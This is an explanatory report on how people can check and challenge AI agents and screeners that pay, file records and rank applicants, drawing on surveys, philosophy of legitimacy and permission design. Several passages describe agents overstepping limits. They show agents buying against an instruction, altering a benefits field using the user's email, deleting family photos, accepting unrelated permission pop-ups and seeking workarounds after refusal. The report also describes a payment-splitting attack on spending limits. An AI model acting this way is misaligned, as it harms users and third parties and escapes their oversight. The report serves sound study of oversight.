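# Checking and challenging AI systems that pay, handle records and screen on people's behalf

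## What AI intermediaries do and what their users can see

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and a service, or between two people, and acts, selects or decides. Examples include a program that orders groceries from a one-line request, a filter that decides which phone calls ring through, and software that ranks job applications before a recruiter opens any of them. Banks have run simpler forms, such as standing orders and fraud filters, for decades. A standing order repeats one instruction on fixed dates, but the newer systems, most of which run on large language models, take a goal in ordinary words and work out the steps themselves. The same request can therefore lead to different actions on different days.

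An agent is an intermediary that acts for a user, such as by buying, filing or changing a record. Screening means deciding which calls, messages or offers reach a user, or which applicants for a job, tenancy, credit or benefits get through. One product can both act and screen. For example, a shopping agent discards many offers before it buys one.

The user gives the instruction. The operator is the organisation that runs the intermediary and can change how it behaves. Operators often rent the underlying language model from another company. The counterparty is the shop, bank, agency or person that the intermediary deals with for the user. Third parties are affected by an action they did not authorise. When an employer uses a screener, the employer is the user and the applicant is a third party, who has the most at stake but no say in the choice of system.

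### How many people let an agent act for them

Very few people appear to use AI intermediaries, though the evidence is limited. The best independent figure comes from Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), for which the research centre NORC interviewed 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. One per cent said they had used a financial service in which AI made decisions or took actions for them without following fixed rules. When asked what they had used, most of that 1% described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection or automatic transfers. Another 29% were unsure whether they had used such a service. The true share could therefore be close to zero or well above 1%.

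Surveys about shopping give higher numbers and measure different things. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that at most 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision, even for cheap things like household supplies. The retail trade magazine Chain Store Age reports surveys by Radial, a logistics company, in which 58% were open to placing an order through an AI assistant and 6% had done so. The 58% and the 11% need not conflict, because people can order through an AI without letting it decide what to buy, and 53% of Radial's respondents would insist on approving any purchase first.

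Large public surveys have barely covered AI systems that act on people's behalf. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found in February that 49% of US adults use chatbots. Its published results include no questions about letting an AI system act for you, though Pew held some questions back. Asked which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named agents. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Next Wave Arrives* that adoption is hard to gauge because companies also apply the word "agent" to systems that only give advice.

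Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own data on 998,481 tool calls, each a single step in which one of its Claude models used outside software, for instance to run code or send a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and finance and e-commerce for a few percent each at most. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures count steps rather than people, come from one company, and rely on classifications made by Claude.

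### Three cases

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. The user sees the unexpected charge and challenges it. The retailer's records show an order through her account, the operator's show her instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task by showing whether this agent, acting for this user, stayed within her limits. It is hard to settle who should bear the loss until someone can establish that.

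Luitel warns that records can fail in the same way when an agent submits a benefits appeal or requests a prescription refill. Suppose a woman asks an agent to put her new address on her benefits file. The form also has a field for the number of adults in the household. The agent has access to her email, finds a message in which her brother offers to help with the move, and changes "one" to "two". She sees a short confirmation that her address is up to date. The benefits agency sees a valid login and a completed form, which it treats as her own statement. The operator can see her instruction and, if it keeps detailed logs, the email that led the agent to add a second adult. The agency's file names her as the source of that change, though she never said that two adults live there. If her payment drops next month, she will have to dispute a statement made in her name. Her brother's own claim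 may also be recalculated, though he authorised nothing.

In the third case, also invented, a woman applies for a job with an employer that uses an AI screener, and receives a two-line rejection. The employer sees a ranked list with her name below the cut-off. The company that operates the screener sees her CV as the software read it, the model version and the score. To check whether she was ranked below the cut-off for a reason that matters for the job, the employer can use its knowledge of the job and the operator can run the model again. But only she could spot that the software read a post she held from 2019 to 2024 as ending in 2019, and nobody shows her how it read her CV.

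People may not know that software made a decision about them. In a Consumer Reports survey, 52% of respondents believed that financial companies use AI to approve or reject credit applications, but only 16% said they had encountered an automated credit decision. Part of that gap exists because not everyone applies for credit, but Consumer Reports thinks it likely that AI has played a larger part in people's dealings than they realise.

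### Why users cannot check as it happens

An agent can go from a list of search results to a paid order before the user has finished reading the list. Requiring it to ask before each step works for short tasks but not for long ones. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Habit also reduces manual approval. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions.

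Anthropic does not interpret this as negligence, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That conclusion is reasonable for programmers, who understand the work and have it in front of them, but it applies poorly to someone who asks an agent to buy a shirt and then does something else while it shops.

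Some products let the user watch the agent work. Quick and colleagues write that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, at its launch in 2025, streamed its actions on screen and required approval before a purchase. A live view like this shows the agent's side of the transaction but not what happens in the shop's or bank's systems, and it gets harder to follow when one request involves many agents. Quick and colleagues note that a single system may combine hundreds or thousands of agents, and that testing each component alone may not fully show how they will behave together.

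The record of a purchase can also be split between companies. In one purchase described in Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce*, the user got a confirmation and delivery details. Consumer Reports' own agent advised on the product and operated the merchant's website, Visa handled the payment, and a company named Skyfire supplied the credentials that let the agent into the site, with each holding its own part of the record.

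Merchants cannot easily reconstruct what an AI agent did. *The Agent Advantage*, a trade survey by PYMNTS, found that no merchant selling through its own site or app could consistently connect visits from AI systems to completed purchases; 37% lost track of the visit before the sale, and 12% could not tell agents from human visitors. The survey covered only 60 managers and asked about marketing, not disputes, but a shop that cannot identify an agent's visit will have trouble tracing it later. The company that supplies the model may know little more. Anthropic cannot reliably group the requests that reach its models through customers' software into sessions, and it could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real or simulated.

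The user usually gets a summary written by the same system that did the task. If the agent misread the instruction, the summary is likely to rest on the same misreading. In the benefits case, the confirmation mentioned the address but left out the household field, and nothing in it would have prompted her to look. Running the task again doesn't show whether the first run was correct either, because language models can give different outputs for the same input.

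### Verifiability, explanation, audit and contestability

People who ask for "transparency" or "accountability" in such systems may want any of several things, and a person can have one without the others. The case of the rejected job applicant shows how they differ.

Verifiability is the degree to which someone other than the operator can establish what the system was told, what software ran and what it did. Suppose the applicant receives proof, which the operator could not have forged afterwards, that a particular version of the screener read this exact text and gave it 61 points against a cut-off of 65. She now knows what happened, but not why she got 61 points or whether similar applicants get the same score, and she has no one to take the matter to.

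An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The rejection might have included the words "insufficient recent experience", which would be clear, plausible and even useful to the applicant, but could be wrong. A language model can produce a sensible reason for almost any outcome, so unless someone other than the operator can examine the scoring, the applicant has only the operator's word that recent experience affected the decision.

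An audit is a systematic test of many cases by someone other than the people who built or run the system. For example, an outside firm might put ten thousand applications through a screener and find that equally qualified men and women pass at the same rate. That finding can be sound even if the software misread one applicant's dates, because an audit establishes how a system treats people in general, and an error in one person's case may not show up in the average.

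Contestability is the degree to which a person can challenge an outcome, have the challenge heard by someone able to change it, and obtain a remedy. Suppose an AI screener rejects an applicant because it misreads the date format on her CV. A recruiter with the authority to overrule the screener could read the CV, see five years of recent work and invite her to an interview. She would have a remedy without any proof, explanation or audit, but the screener would also reject the next applicant who used that date format, because nobody had found out what went wrong.

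When Consumer Reports asked what would increase trust in a financial company's use of AI, 51% of respondents chose independent audits and 50% chose a simple way to dispute or appeal decisions. When it asked what would make people more comfortable with agents that make financial decisions, 42% chose being able to dispute or appeal an action and 38% chose a clear explanation. Respondents could choose as many options as they liked, so the results don't measure which option they would give up for another.

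### Access tokens, hashes and digital signatures

Most technical proposals for checking an agent rely on three devices that long predate agents.

An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as evidence that a program may use someone's account. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, the user logs in at the shop's own site and agrees to give the agent access. The shop's system then issues a token, which the agent presents with each request, so the user does not have to give the agent a password. The token permits certain actions until it expires, whatever the agent's reason for taking them. This is how the shirt order could go through. As Luitel explains, the user may have approved access weeks earlier, and the token still permits checkout today. Her instruction to look and not buy stays with the operator, and the shop cannot see it.

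A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "do not buy" to "do buy" gives a completely different one. With a sound formula, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the operator gives the shop a hash of the user's instruction on Monday, the shop can detect a different instruction on Friday because its hash would differ. A matching hash shows only that the instruction is unchanged, so it would not reveal that the operator had recorded the wrong instruction on Monday. A hash also does little to conceal a short text, since anyone can run the formula on the few likely instructions and compare the results.

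A digital signature also shows who signed a document. The signer has two linked keys, one private and one public. Software computes a hash of the document and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document. In the design that Luitel proposes, the operator turns the user's words into a rule (in the shirt example, to search for 15 minutes and not buy), the user approves the rule, and the operator signs the record that contains it. The retailer and the payment service can check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. Mandates, the signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay, use the same technique.

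A valid signature is not evidence that the user understood the rule or that the rule fairly represented what she said. It does not block a purchase either, so the shirt order fails only if the retailer checks the signed rule before taking the money.

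## Why intermediaries with honest operators still need checks

In the cases of the shirt, the benefits file and the job application, no operator set out to cheat anyone. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that honest operators would still need outside supervision even if agents followed instructions and screeners read dates correctly. They reason that an intermediary gives its operator power over other people, and that the operator has to answer for that power even when using it well.

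### How an intermediary gives power to its operator

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. He counts social networks, search engines, email filters and AI agents as intermediaries, but excludes software that only advises someone, such as a risk score that a judge consults, because it carries nothing between two people. A hiring screener seems to count as an intermediary if it decides which applications reach the recruiter.

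Lazar begins with the operator's power over the people it connects. What they can say or do to each other through the intermediary depends on what its designers made possible. In Horizons, Meta's virtual world, users cannot grope one another's avatars because Meta put a boundary around each avatar instead of just writing a rule against groping. Few people would object to that boundary, but an operator can use the same technique to remove any option it would rather people did not have. If the designers of a shopping agent leave out a way to cancel orders, nobody who shops through it can cancel one.

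An intermediary also changes the balance of power between the people it connects. Lazar points out that other users cause many of the harms people suffer online, by harassing or deceiving people the platform lets them reach. An agent could also shift the balance without anyone intending it. If it considers only shops whose catalogues are easy for software to read, those shops take customers from the rest.

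Over millions of dealings, such choices reshape markets and habits. Lazar thinks this power is unusual because it reaches as far as a law or a custom, yet one organisation can change it at will. Unlike a legislature passing a new law, Mark Zuckerberg did not have to announce his change or get most people to follow it when he decided to make Facebook's News Feed spread less polarising political content.

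### Why good ends are not enough

Lazar argues that power over others always needs a justification, because it exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, places one party above another, and lets a few people set terms that everyone else must live with. He would keep intermediaries, since people gain too much from them and someone has to set rules for the dealings that pass through them. But he denies that benefits that outweigh the harms justify the power to set those rules. Suppose an operator alone decides what counts as a suspicious call, and so far its filter has blocked only fraudsters. Its users still have no protection if the operator changes its mind, and anyone who disagrees with its definition of "suspicious" cannot influence it.

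A full justification of an intermediary's power has to cover what the power is for, how its holder uses it and who holds it. Being honest and offering a good product justifies only what the power is for. To justify how it uses the power, an operator must keep within stated limits, apply known rules consistently, let people contest decisions and answer for misconduct. The holder also needs authority, which Lazar thinks must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. His example is the Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews Meta's decisions on content. He finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but says it lacks authority to govern because Meta alone decided to create it.

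The theory's demands grow with the stakes, so it does not require anything as absurd as a vote before someone can release a grocery agent. The demands are strictest for those who govern, meaning those who settle and enforce the rules of an institution or community. An agent that buys one shirt governs nobody, but an operator comes much closer to governing if its software determines what counts as recent experience for most job applicants in a city.

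In an earlier work, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, tells only the constables and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter cannot show that the order carries any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer any. A benefits agency that receives a form from an agent is in a similar position to the passer-by, unless it can check that the claimant authorised the form's contents.

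Publicity also affects risk because, Lazar argues, people who do not know how a system reaches its decisions must assume a substantial chance that it reaches them unreliably. The operator should be able to show on demand which rules the system applied, what evidence it used and who had the authority to choose them. Lazar does not ask for an explanation of every decision or for the mathematics inside a model. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system relied on averaging people's income, a rule that he says it should not have applied.

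An explanation may still leave people dependent on whoever supplies it. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on government algorithms, argues that dependence results from two common remedies meant to empower individuals: opening the system to view, and telling people what would have changed their result. Anyone who receives an explanation needs some way to test it and act on it.

### Dependence on goodwill

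Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, reach a similar conclusion from a different idea of freedom. They hold that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Suppose an operator runs a fair call filter but could, without telling anyone, start letting through calls from companies that pay. On this view, the filter's users already lack some freedom because they depend on the operator's goodwill. They would be free in this respect only if they, or someone answerable to them, could stop the change.

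Lazar does not rest his case on this idea. He thinks nobody can eliminate the possibility of such interference, or should want to, and that the republican ideal merges separate concerns about risk, equality and self-government. He asks instead how likely wrongful interference is. If likelihood is what matters, an honest operator's long clean record and heavy penalties for cheating reduce the threat to users' liberty, though a republican would still want a control that users hold. Lazar also demands such controls, but on grounds of equality and self-government, so the two positions differ less in practice.

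Many ordinary relationships would count as threats to freedom if the republican test were applied without limits. A household depends on its plumber's goodwill, for example, but few people feel less free because of it. Dependence matters more when it is hard to leave or when people would not notice interference, and a user who sees only an agent's summary may well not notice it.

### Results, consent and competition

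Many people would answer that they just want good results. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar accepts this but thinks medicine is a special case, because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want much the same thing. Those conditions often don't hold elsewhere. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether he would have been arrested if released. An employer likewise never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

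Results are a better guide to an agent's performance in shopping. A buyer can see whether the shirt arrived, matches the description and cost less than $30, though she cannot see whether the agent passed over a cheaper one. Lazar also objects in principle, saying that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. That comparison fits a government or a dominant platform better than an agent that its user can quickly delete.

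There is also a practical objection to relying on results. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points to social media, which gave far more people an audience but still suffered a crisis of trust because the public questioned why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe a power is rightful, so this history shows that good performance does not secure acceptance, but not whether the companies deserved it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) warns against confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy or efficiency.

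The user's consent, given by choosing the agent and accepting its terms, is at most a partial defence. Lazar argues that consent counts only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, others can tell that she agreed, and she can withdraw. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad, a neighbour who sees him drive off needs some sign that you agreed, such as the keys. An access token works like the keys, but it does not show that the user foresaw a particular purchase or still agrees to it. Better records and easy ways to withdraw could fix much of this, but the brother in the benefits case and a job applicant who never chose the screener would still not have consented.

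Democratic approval has its own difficulties. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* examines consent, public reason and democratic authorisation, and finds that the prevailing philosophical view of legitimacy is ill-suited to showing when automated decision systems are legitimate. This is also a problem for Lazar, who says that those in power need at least a licence from the wider political community but does not say what that licence would look like for a private company's agent. Abiri is more specific, and asks for rules made in institutions the public already recognises, reasons people can follow, and an impartial review that can correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

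Competition should correct faults that customers notice and can compare, because they can leave an operator that serves them badly, but other faults still need checks. The woman with the benefits file received a confirmation that looked fine, so she had no reason to leave. Competition also favours whoever chooses the product. Employers choose hiring screeners, so operators compete to please employers, and an applicant cannot send her CV through a rival product.

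### Starting from the people affected

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023) comments on the lectures behind Lazar's essay. She agrees that designing an intermediary is a form of governing, but she would start by asking what opportunities people need to avoid oppression, rather than starting with the people who hold power. She would then demand a justification for any limit on those opportunities, whoever imposed it. This approach also covers harm that no single person controls. She argues that it is unjust when the uncoordinated actions of many people leave one group powerless, even if nobody has governed without the right to do so.

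Jørgensen also thinks Lazar overstates the contrast between law and software. Lazar argues that a law generally has to be public and that people can break it, whereas an intermediary can quietly make disobedience impossible. Jørgensen replies that law can make disobedience impossible too. She notes that American women could not hold credit in their own names until 1974 because the system did not recognise them as eligible. For her, the important difference is between kinds of option. Some, such as marriage or a credit history, exist only because institutions create them, and an institution can remove them completely by withholding recognition. Others, such as speech, take too many forms for anyone to block entirely. Protesters in China evaded censors by holding up blank paper in the street and by publishing long posts online that repeated the words "good", "yes" and "correct".

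This distinction matters for contestability because an appeal exists only if an institution creates it. A rejected applicant can complain in many ways, but nobody will reconsider her application unless the employer has a procedure for it and a person with authority to change the result. The employer can therefore deny her an appeal without prohibiting anything. Jørgensen concludes that finding the right ruler is not enough, and that people should have appropriate influence over the rules that govern them online. She does not specify how much influence, or through what body.

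### When many employers share one error

Hiring software can cause harm that no single person intends or controls. Suppose ten honest employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screener with the same settings and the same 20% error rate, it repeats its mistakes at every employer, and one qualified applicant in five is rejected by all ten.

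| How the ten employers screen | Wrong rejections at each employer | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent screeners | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Five independent screeners, two employers each | 20% | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Two independent screeners, five employers each | 20% | 1 in 25 |
| One shared screener | 20% | 1 in 5 |
| One shared screener with half the errors | 10% | 1 in 10 |

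In each of the first four rows, a qualified applicant can expect an average of two wrongful rejections from ten applications. With independent screeners, almost every qualified applicant passes at least one screen. With a shared screener, most are never wrongly rejected, but one in five is rejected all ten times. Halving the shared screener's error rate halves the share rejected everywhere, but that still leaves one in ten, far more than with ten independent screeners that each make twice as many mistakes.

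An audit of any single employer would find the same 20% in each of the first four rows. If the errors fell evenly on men and women, a test for bias between them would find no difference. To see the problem, someone would have to track the same applicants across employers. No employer has the records to do that, and the operator of the shared screener may be the only party that does.

Real hiring lies somewhere between these extremes. Recruiters who read CVs by hand often share the same prejudices, so their errors are not independent and one in ten million is too optimistic. Employers who share a screener may set different cut-offs or look for different skills, which makes one in five too pessimistic. But separate products can also share a fault, especially if their operators rent the same language model. Suppose ten employers use ten different screeners, which wrongly reject an average of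 20% of qualified applicants. If all ten screeners reject the 5% of qualified applicants who use a particular date format, and their other errors are independent, about one qualified applicant in 20 will be rejected by every employer.

Lazar describes a similar concentration in American criminal justice. Northpointe owns COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about pretrial detention. The company's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, no individual could do this without going through legislatures or courts. An advantage of a shared system is that a single repair can correct a mistake everywhere, but somebody first has to notice the mistake and reach a person who can fix it.

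### What happened to four earlier technologies

People have used software that acts for them since the 1990s. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare the histories of ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. They draw mainly on published research to trace the main actors and turning points in each case. They chose cases that developed differently, from lasting community control to none, and asked who controlled the infrastructure, what information the software could access and what goals its makers built into it.

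The history of spam filters is the most relevant to honest operators. In the late 1990s volunteers began publishing lists of addresses that sent spam. Their criteria were fairly open, any mail operator could use the lists, and a listed sender could argue for removal. From the mid-2000s criminals sent spam through networks of hijacked home computers, and the large email providers turned to classifiers trained on data from many customers. Senders get no explanation from these classifiers when a message fails to arrive. The main industry forum for standards restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. Users now see much less spam, but small senders struggle to reach inboxes and have lost the organised means of challenging the criteria. Gamba and colleagues leave open whether spam could have been reduced this much without that loss.

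Ad blocking only partly followed this pattern. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of what to block that anyone could copy and change. In 2017 an industry coalition that included Google set standards for acceptable advertising, and Google's Chrome began to enforce them in 2019. Google also announced limits on how extensions could filter pages, which reduced what blockers could do in Chrome. Firefox kept the older system, and the blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there.

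The makers of recommender systems controlled the data, the ranking and the objectives from the start, so outsiders never had a comparable chance to check or challenge them. Financial advice was regulated, and European rules required firms to document how they assessed a customer's attitude to risk. Yet audits between about 2018 and 2020 found that some of the questions firms asked had no observable effect on the customer's risk category, and that different firms could give the same customer the same risk label but very different portfolios.

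Gamba and colleagues derive from these histories three conditions for organised challenge, all of which the volunteer spam lists lost. People need a way to gather the relevant knowledge without the platform's cooperation, infrastructure the platform does not control, and a formal way to dispute decisions.

Each history has other possible explanations. Spam's decline is usually credited to the large providers' better classifiers, and Google defended its changes to Chrome on grounds of security and speed. The volunteers' work also had faults. About 90% of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing, and wrong entries could last for months. Gamba and colleagues accept that such explanations fit particular moments but say they do not explain the whole pattern. They argue that good performance does not depend on central control, since uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more advertising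 than Chrome does. This is weak evidence, because Chrome's standard was never meant to block most advertising.

Another explanation is that the market gave users what they preferred, but Gamba and colleagues reply that users of recommender systems never had meaningfully different versions to choose from. Browser users did have a choice, but switching to Firefox leaves Chrome's standard in place for everyone else. The evidence cannot establish a general rule because it comes from four cases in the United States and Europe, and Gamba and colleagues judged for themselves how far each case met the three conditions. The history of spam still shows that a service can improve for its users while the people it affects lose the means to challenge it.

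Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI agents to outside services. Its specification defines, among other things, what counts as a tool that an agent may use and which data may flow with whose permission. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Anyone can read the specification and propose changes, but a board drawn from the highest-paying members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, decides on strategy, budget and membership. User organisations have no formal standing, and people affected by a decision have no procedure for contesting it. The protocol had an industry board about a year after its release, whereas EasyList ran for five years before a company introduced paid exceptions to ad blocking.

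Their reading is a forecast, and the protocol is still more open than the spam classifiers were. Its licence lets anyone run their own software at both ends of a connection. Most agents, however, run on a provider's computers, and the provider decides which services they may reach. Gamba and colleagues would give user representatives formal standing, let outsiders inspect what agents do, and create a way to challenge the specification when it harms users. They would back these measures with a duty of loyalty like a financial adviser's.

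### Where stronger checks are needed

Intermediaries need more scrutiny when they have few substitutes. Someone who dislikes her grocery agent can install another or walk to the shop, and the risk of losing her gives the operator a reason to treat her well. But if every employer in her trade uses the same screener, or only one agent works with her benefits agency, she cannot protect herself by leaving, so someone outside the operator has to examine how the system works.

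Actions with irreversible effects need a check beforehand, because most remedies come too late. An applicant who wins an appeal after two months, for example, will not recover a flat that has gone to another tenant. Such actions can be numerous even when they are a small share of the total. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls.

Small effects add up when a system reaches many people. Lazar notes that a platform's decision to promote or demote one post may matter little to its author, but such decisions across the platform can shape public debate. Individual complaints are a poor way to find these problems because each person sees only her own result. Systems that handle many people's cases therefore need tests across many cases as well as a route for complaints.

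The case for outside checks is clearest when an intermediary affects third parties, because they did not choose the operator and cannot switch to another. The brother in the benefits case cannot see his sister's instruction or the form the agent filed. His first sign of trouble may be a smaller payment, and a complaints procedure open only to the agent's user would not help him.

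## Setting limits and approval points before the system acts

A user has the most control over an agent before it starts work. She can limit which accounts and data it may use, what it may do with them, how much it may spend and how long its permission lasts. She also has to decide whether it may pass work to other agents, and she needs a way to withdraw permission. Once the agent is running, her control depends largely on approval points, where it must stop until a person or a fixed rule allows it to continue.

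### What to decide before the agent starts

An agent often gets more access than its task requires. The woman who wanted a new address on her benefits file needed an agent that could change one field, but hers could change every field and read her email. That access is how her brother came to be listed as part of her household. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, add that a permission should name the people it covers as well as the accounts. For example, access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

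The actions a system can take need limits too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who had Anthropic's Claude Cowork clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. Permission to move files but not delete them would have been enough for tidying.

A spending limit on each payment does little without a limit on the total, because an agent limited to $50 per order can spend $1,000 in 20 orders. In simulations from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split one payment into smaller ones succeeded every time when only single payments had a limit, and never when the total had one.

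Permission should also expire. The token that let the shirt order through came from an approval weeks earlier, and a one-day limit would have forced the agent to ask again. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that the European Union's digital identity wallet can hold such limits, for instance that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, and that a shop can check them before it sells. She writes that under most European civil law, a purchase outside the limits generally does not bind the user unless the agent appeared to have authority. Limits that the shop can read may therefore protect the user even when the agent ignores them.

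If an agent may hire other agents, the limits have to cover them as well. Three helpers that each inherit a $100 limit can spend $300 between them, so their spending should count towards one total. Withdrawing the first agent's permission should also end theirs. Withdrawal stops future actions but does not reverse past ones. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose revocable certificates of what an agent may use and how freely it may act, and separate "rollbacks" that undo what it has already done.

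An agent should not be able to widen its own limits. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four AI models that operate phones. Each was shown the same out-of-place calendar permission pop-up during different tasks. The models granted the permission in 6 of 41 trials when the task concerned music and in 43 of 56 when it concerned the calendar. They seem to have accepted the request because it looked related to the task.

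An agent can stay within precise permissions and still do more than the user asked, as software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Agents also tend to look for another way to proceed when a user refuses an action, which helps if the user objected to one particular file but not if she objected to the whole idea.

### Standing permission, permission for one task and approval of each action

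Standing permission lets an agent repeat a type of action until the user withdraws it. It suits cheap, reversible routines such as reordering groceries, but people often grant it to stop the questions. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and 3 said they read prompts carefully. The study also tested standing permission limited to a defined area, such as one project folder or email addresses at one company. Participants granted this limited permission about 3.5 times as often as the ordinary kind, which gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool.

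A user can give an agent permission for one task by approving its plan, and the permission ends when the agent has carried out the plan. People seem to consider plans more carefully than single steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a mistake. A plan also can't account for everything the agent will discover along the way, such as a fare that rises before the agent books.

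In theory, approving each action gives users the most control, but it takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred doing a task alone to reviewing everything the agent did. Most participants checked only at the end, and when something had gone wrong, they had to read the agent's history from the beginning to find where.

Programmers can avoid part of this trade-off with a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act freely because it cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox helps less with shopping or benefits forms, because those tasks require the agent to change something outside it.

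### When an agent should stop and ask

An approval point is worth having when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the trouble it causes. The agent should therefore interrupt when:

chance of error × chance that the person would catch it × loss > cost of interrupting

This applies the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the disturbance of the notification, the time it takes to answer and the delay while the task waits as drawbacks of interrupting.

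Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of payments, its user catches half of the mistakes when asked, and each interruption takes $1 worth of her time. For a $30 purchase, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $30, or 30 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. For a $40,000 transfer, asking prevents an expected loss of $400, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is a $100 payment. Asking about the transfer would be worthwhile even if the agent made a mistake in only one of every thousand payments, because it would still prevent an expected loss of $20.

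The result depends on whose losses count. Suppose the extra adult on the benefits form leaves the woman's own payment unchanged but costs her brother $600. If the agent counts only its user's losses, it should never ask about that field. If his loss counts too, asking is worth $6. But if she knows little about his benefits and would catch only 10% of such errors, asking her prevents $1.20 of expected loss, and asking him would probably prevent more.

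If someone can undo an action, only the unrecoverable part of the loss counts. That part is $5 if the shirt can be returned for $5 in postage, and $500 if the bank can recover all but $500 of the transfer.

| Action | Loss that counts | Expected loss that asking prevents | Worth a $1 interruption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 shirt, no returns | $30 | $0.30 | No |
| $30 shirt, returnable for $5 | $5 | $0.05 | No |
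| $40,000 transfer, no way to recover it | $40,000 | $400 | Yes |
| $40,000 transfer, all but $500 recoverable | $500 | $5 | Yes |
| Benefits form, user's losses only | $0 | $0 | No |
| Benefits form, brother's loss included | $600 | $6 | Yes |

Some irreversible losses have no sensible price. Few people could say what 15 years of family photos are worth, so requiring approval for every deletion is easier than estimating the loss each time.

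The rule compares asking the user with going ahead, but she can also do the job herself. If she catches half of the errors, about 1% of the transfers she approves will still be wrong, an expected loss of about $400 on $40,000. If she can reliably make the transfer herself with $50 worth of effort, she should not delegate it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for agents that rely on stored information which may be false. Checking is worthwhile only when the possible loss is in a middle range, because with a smaller loss the agent may as well act without checking. With a larger one, an unreliable checker's approval leaves too much risk, so the agent should not act and the check is wasted.

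Each approval request can also make the next one less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who tire as requests accumulate and found that asking about every risky action can be less safe than asking about only some of them. It did not test this on people.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

People had trouble supervising automation before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to supervise machines while depriving them of the practice they need to step in. Parasuraman and Riley showed in 1997 how people rely on automation too much or too little. This work explains why attention lapses, but only newer studies can indicate how often people catch mistakes made by today's agents.

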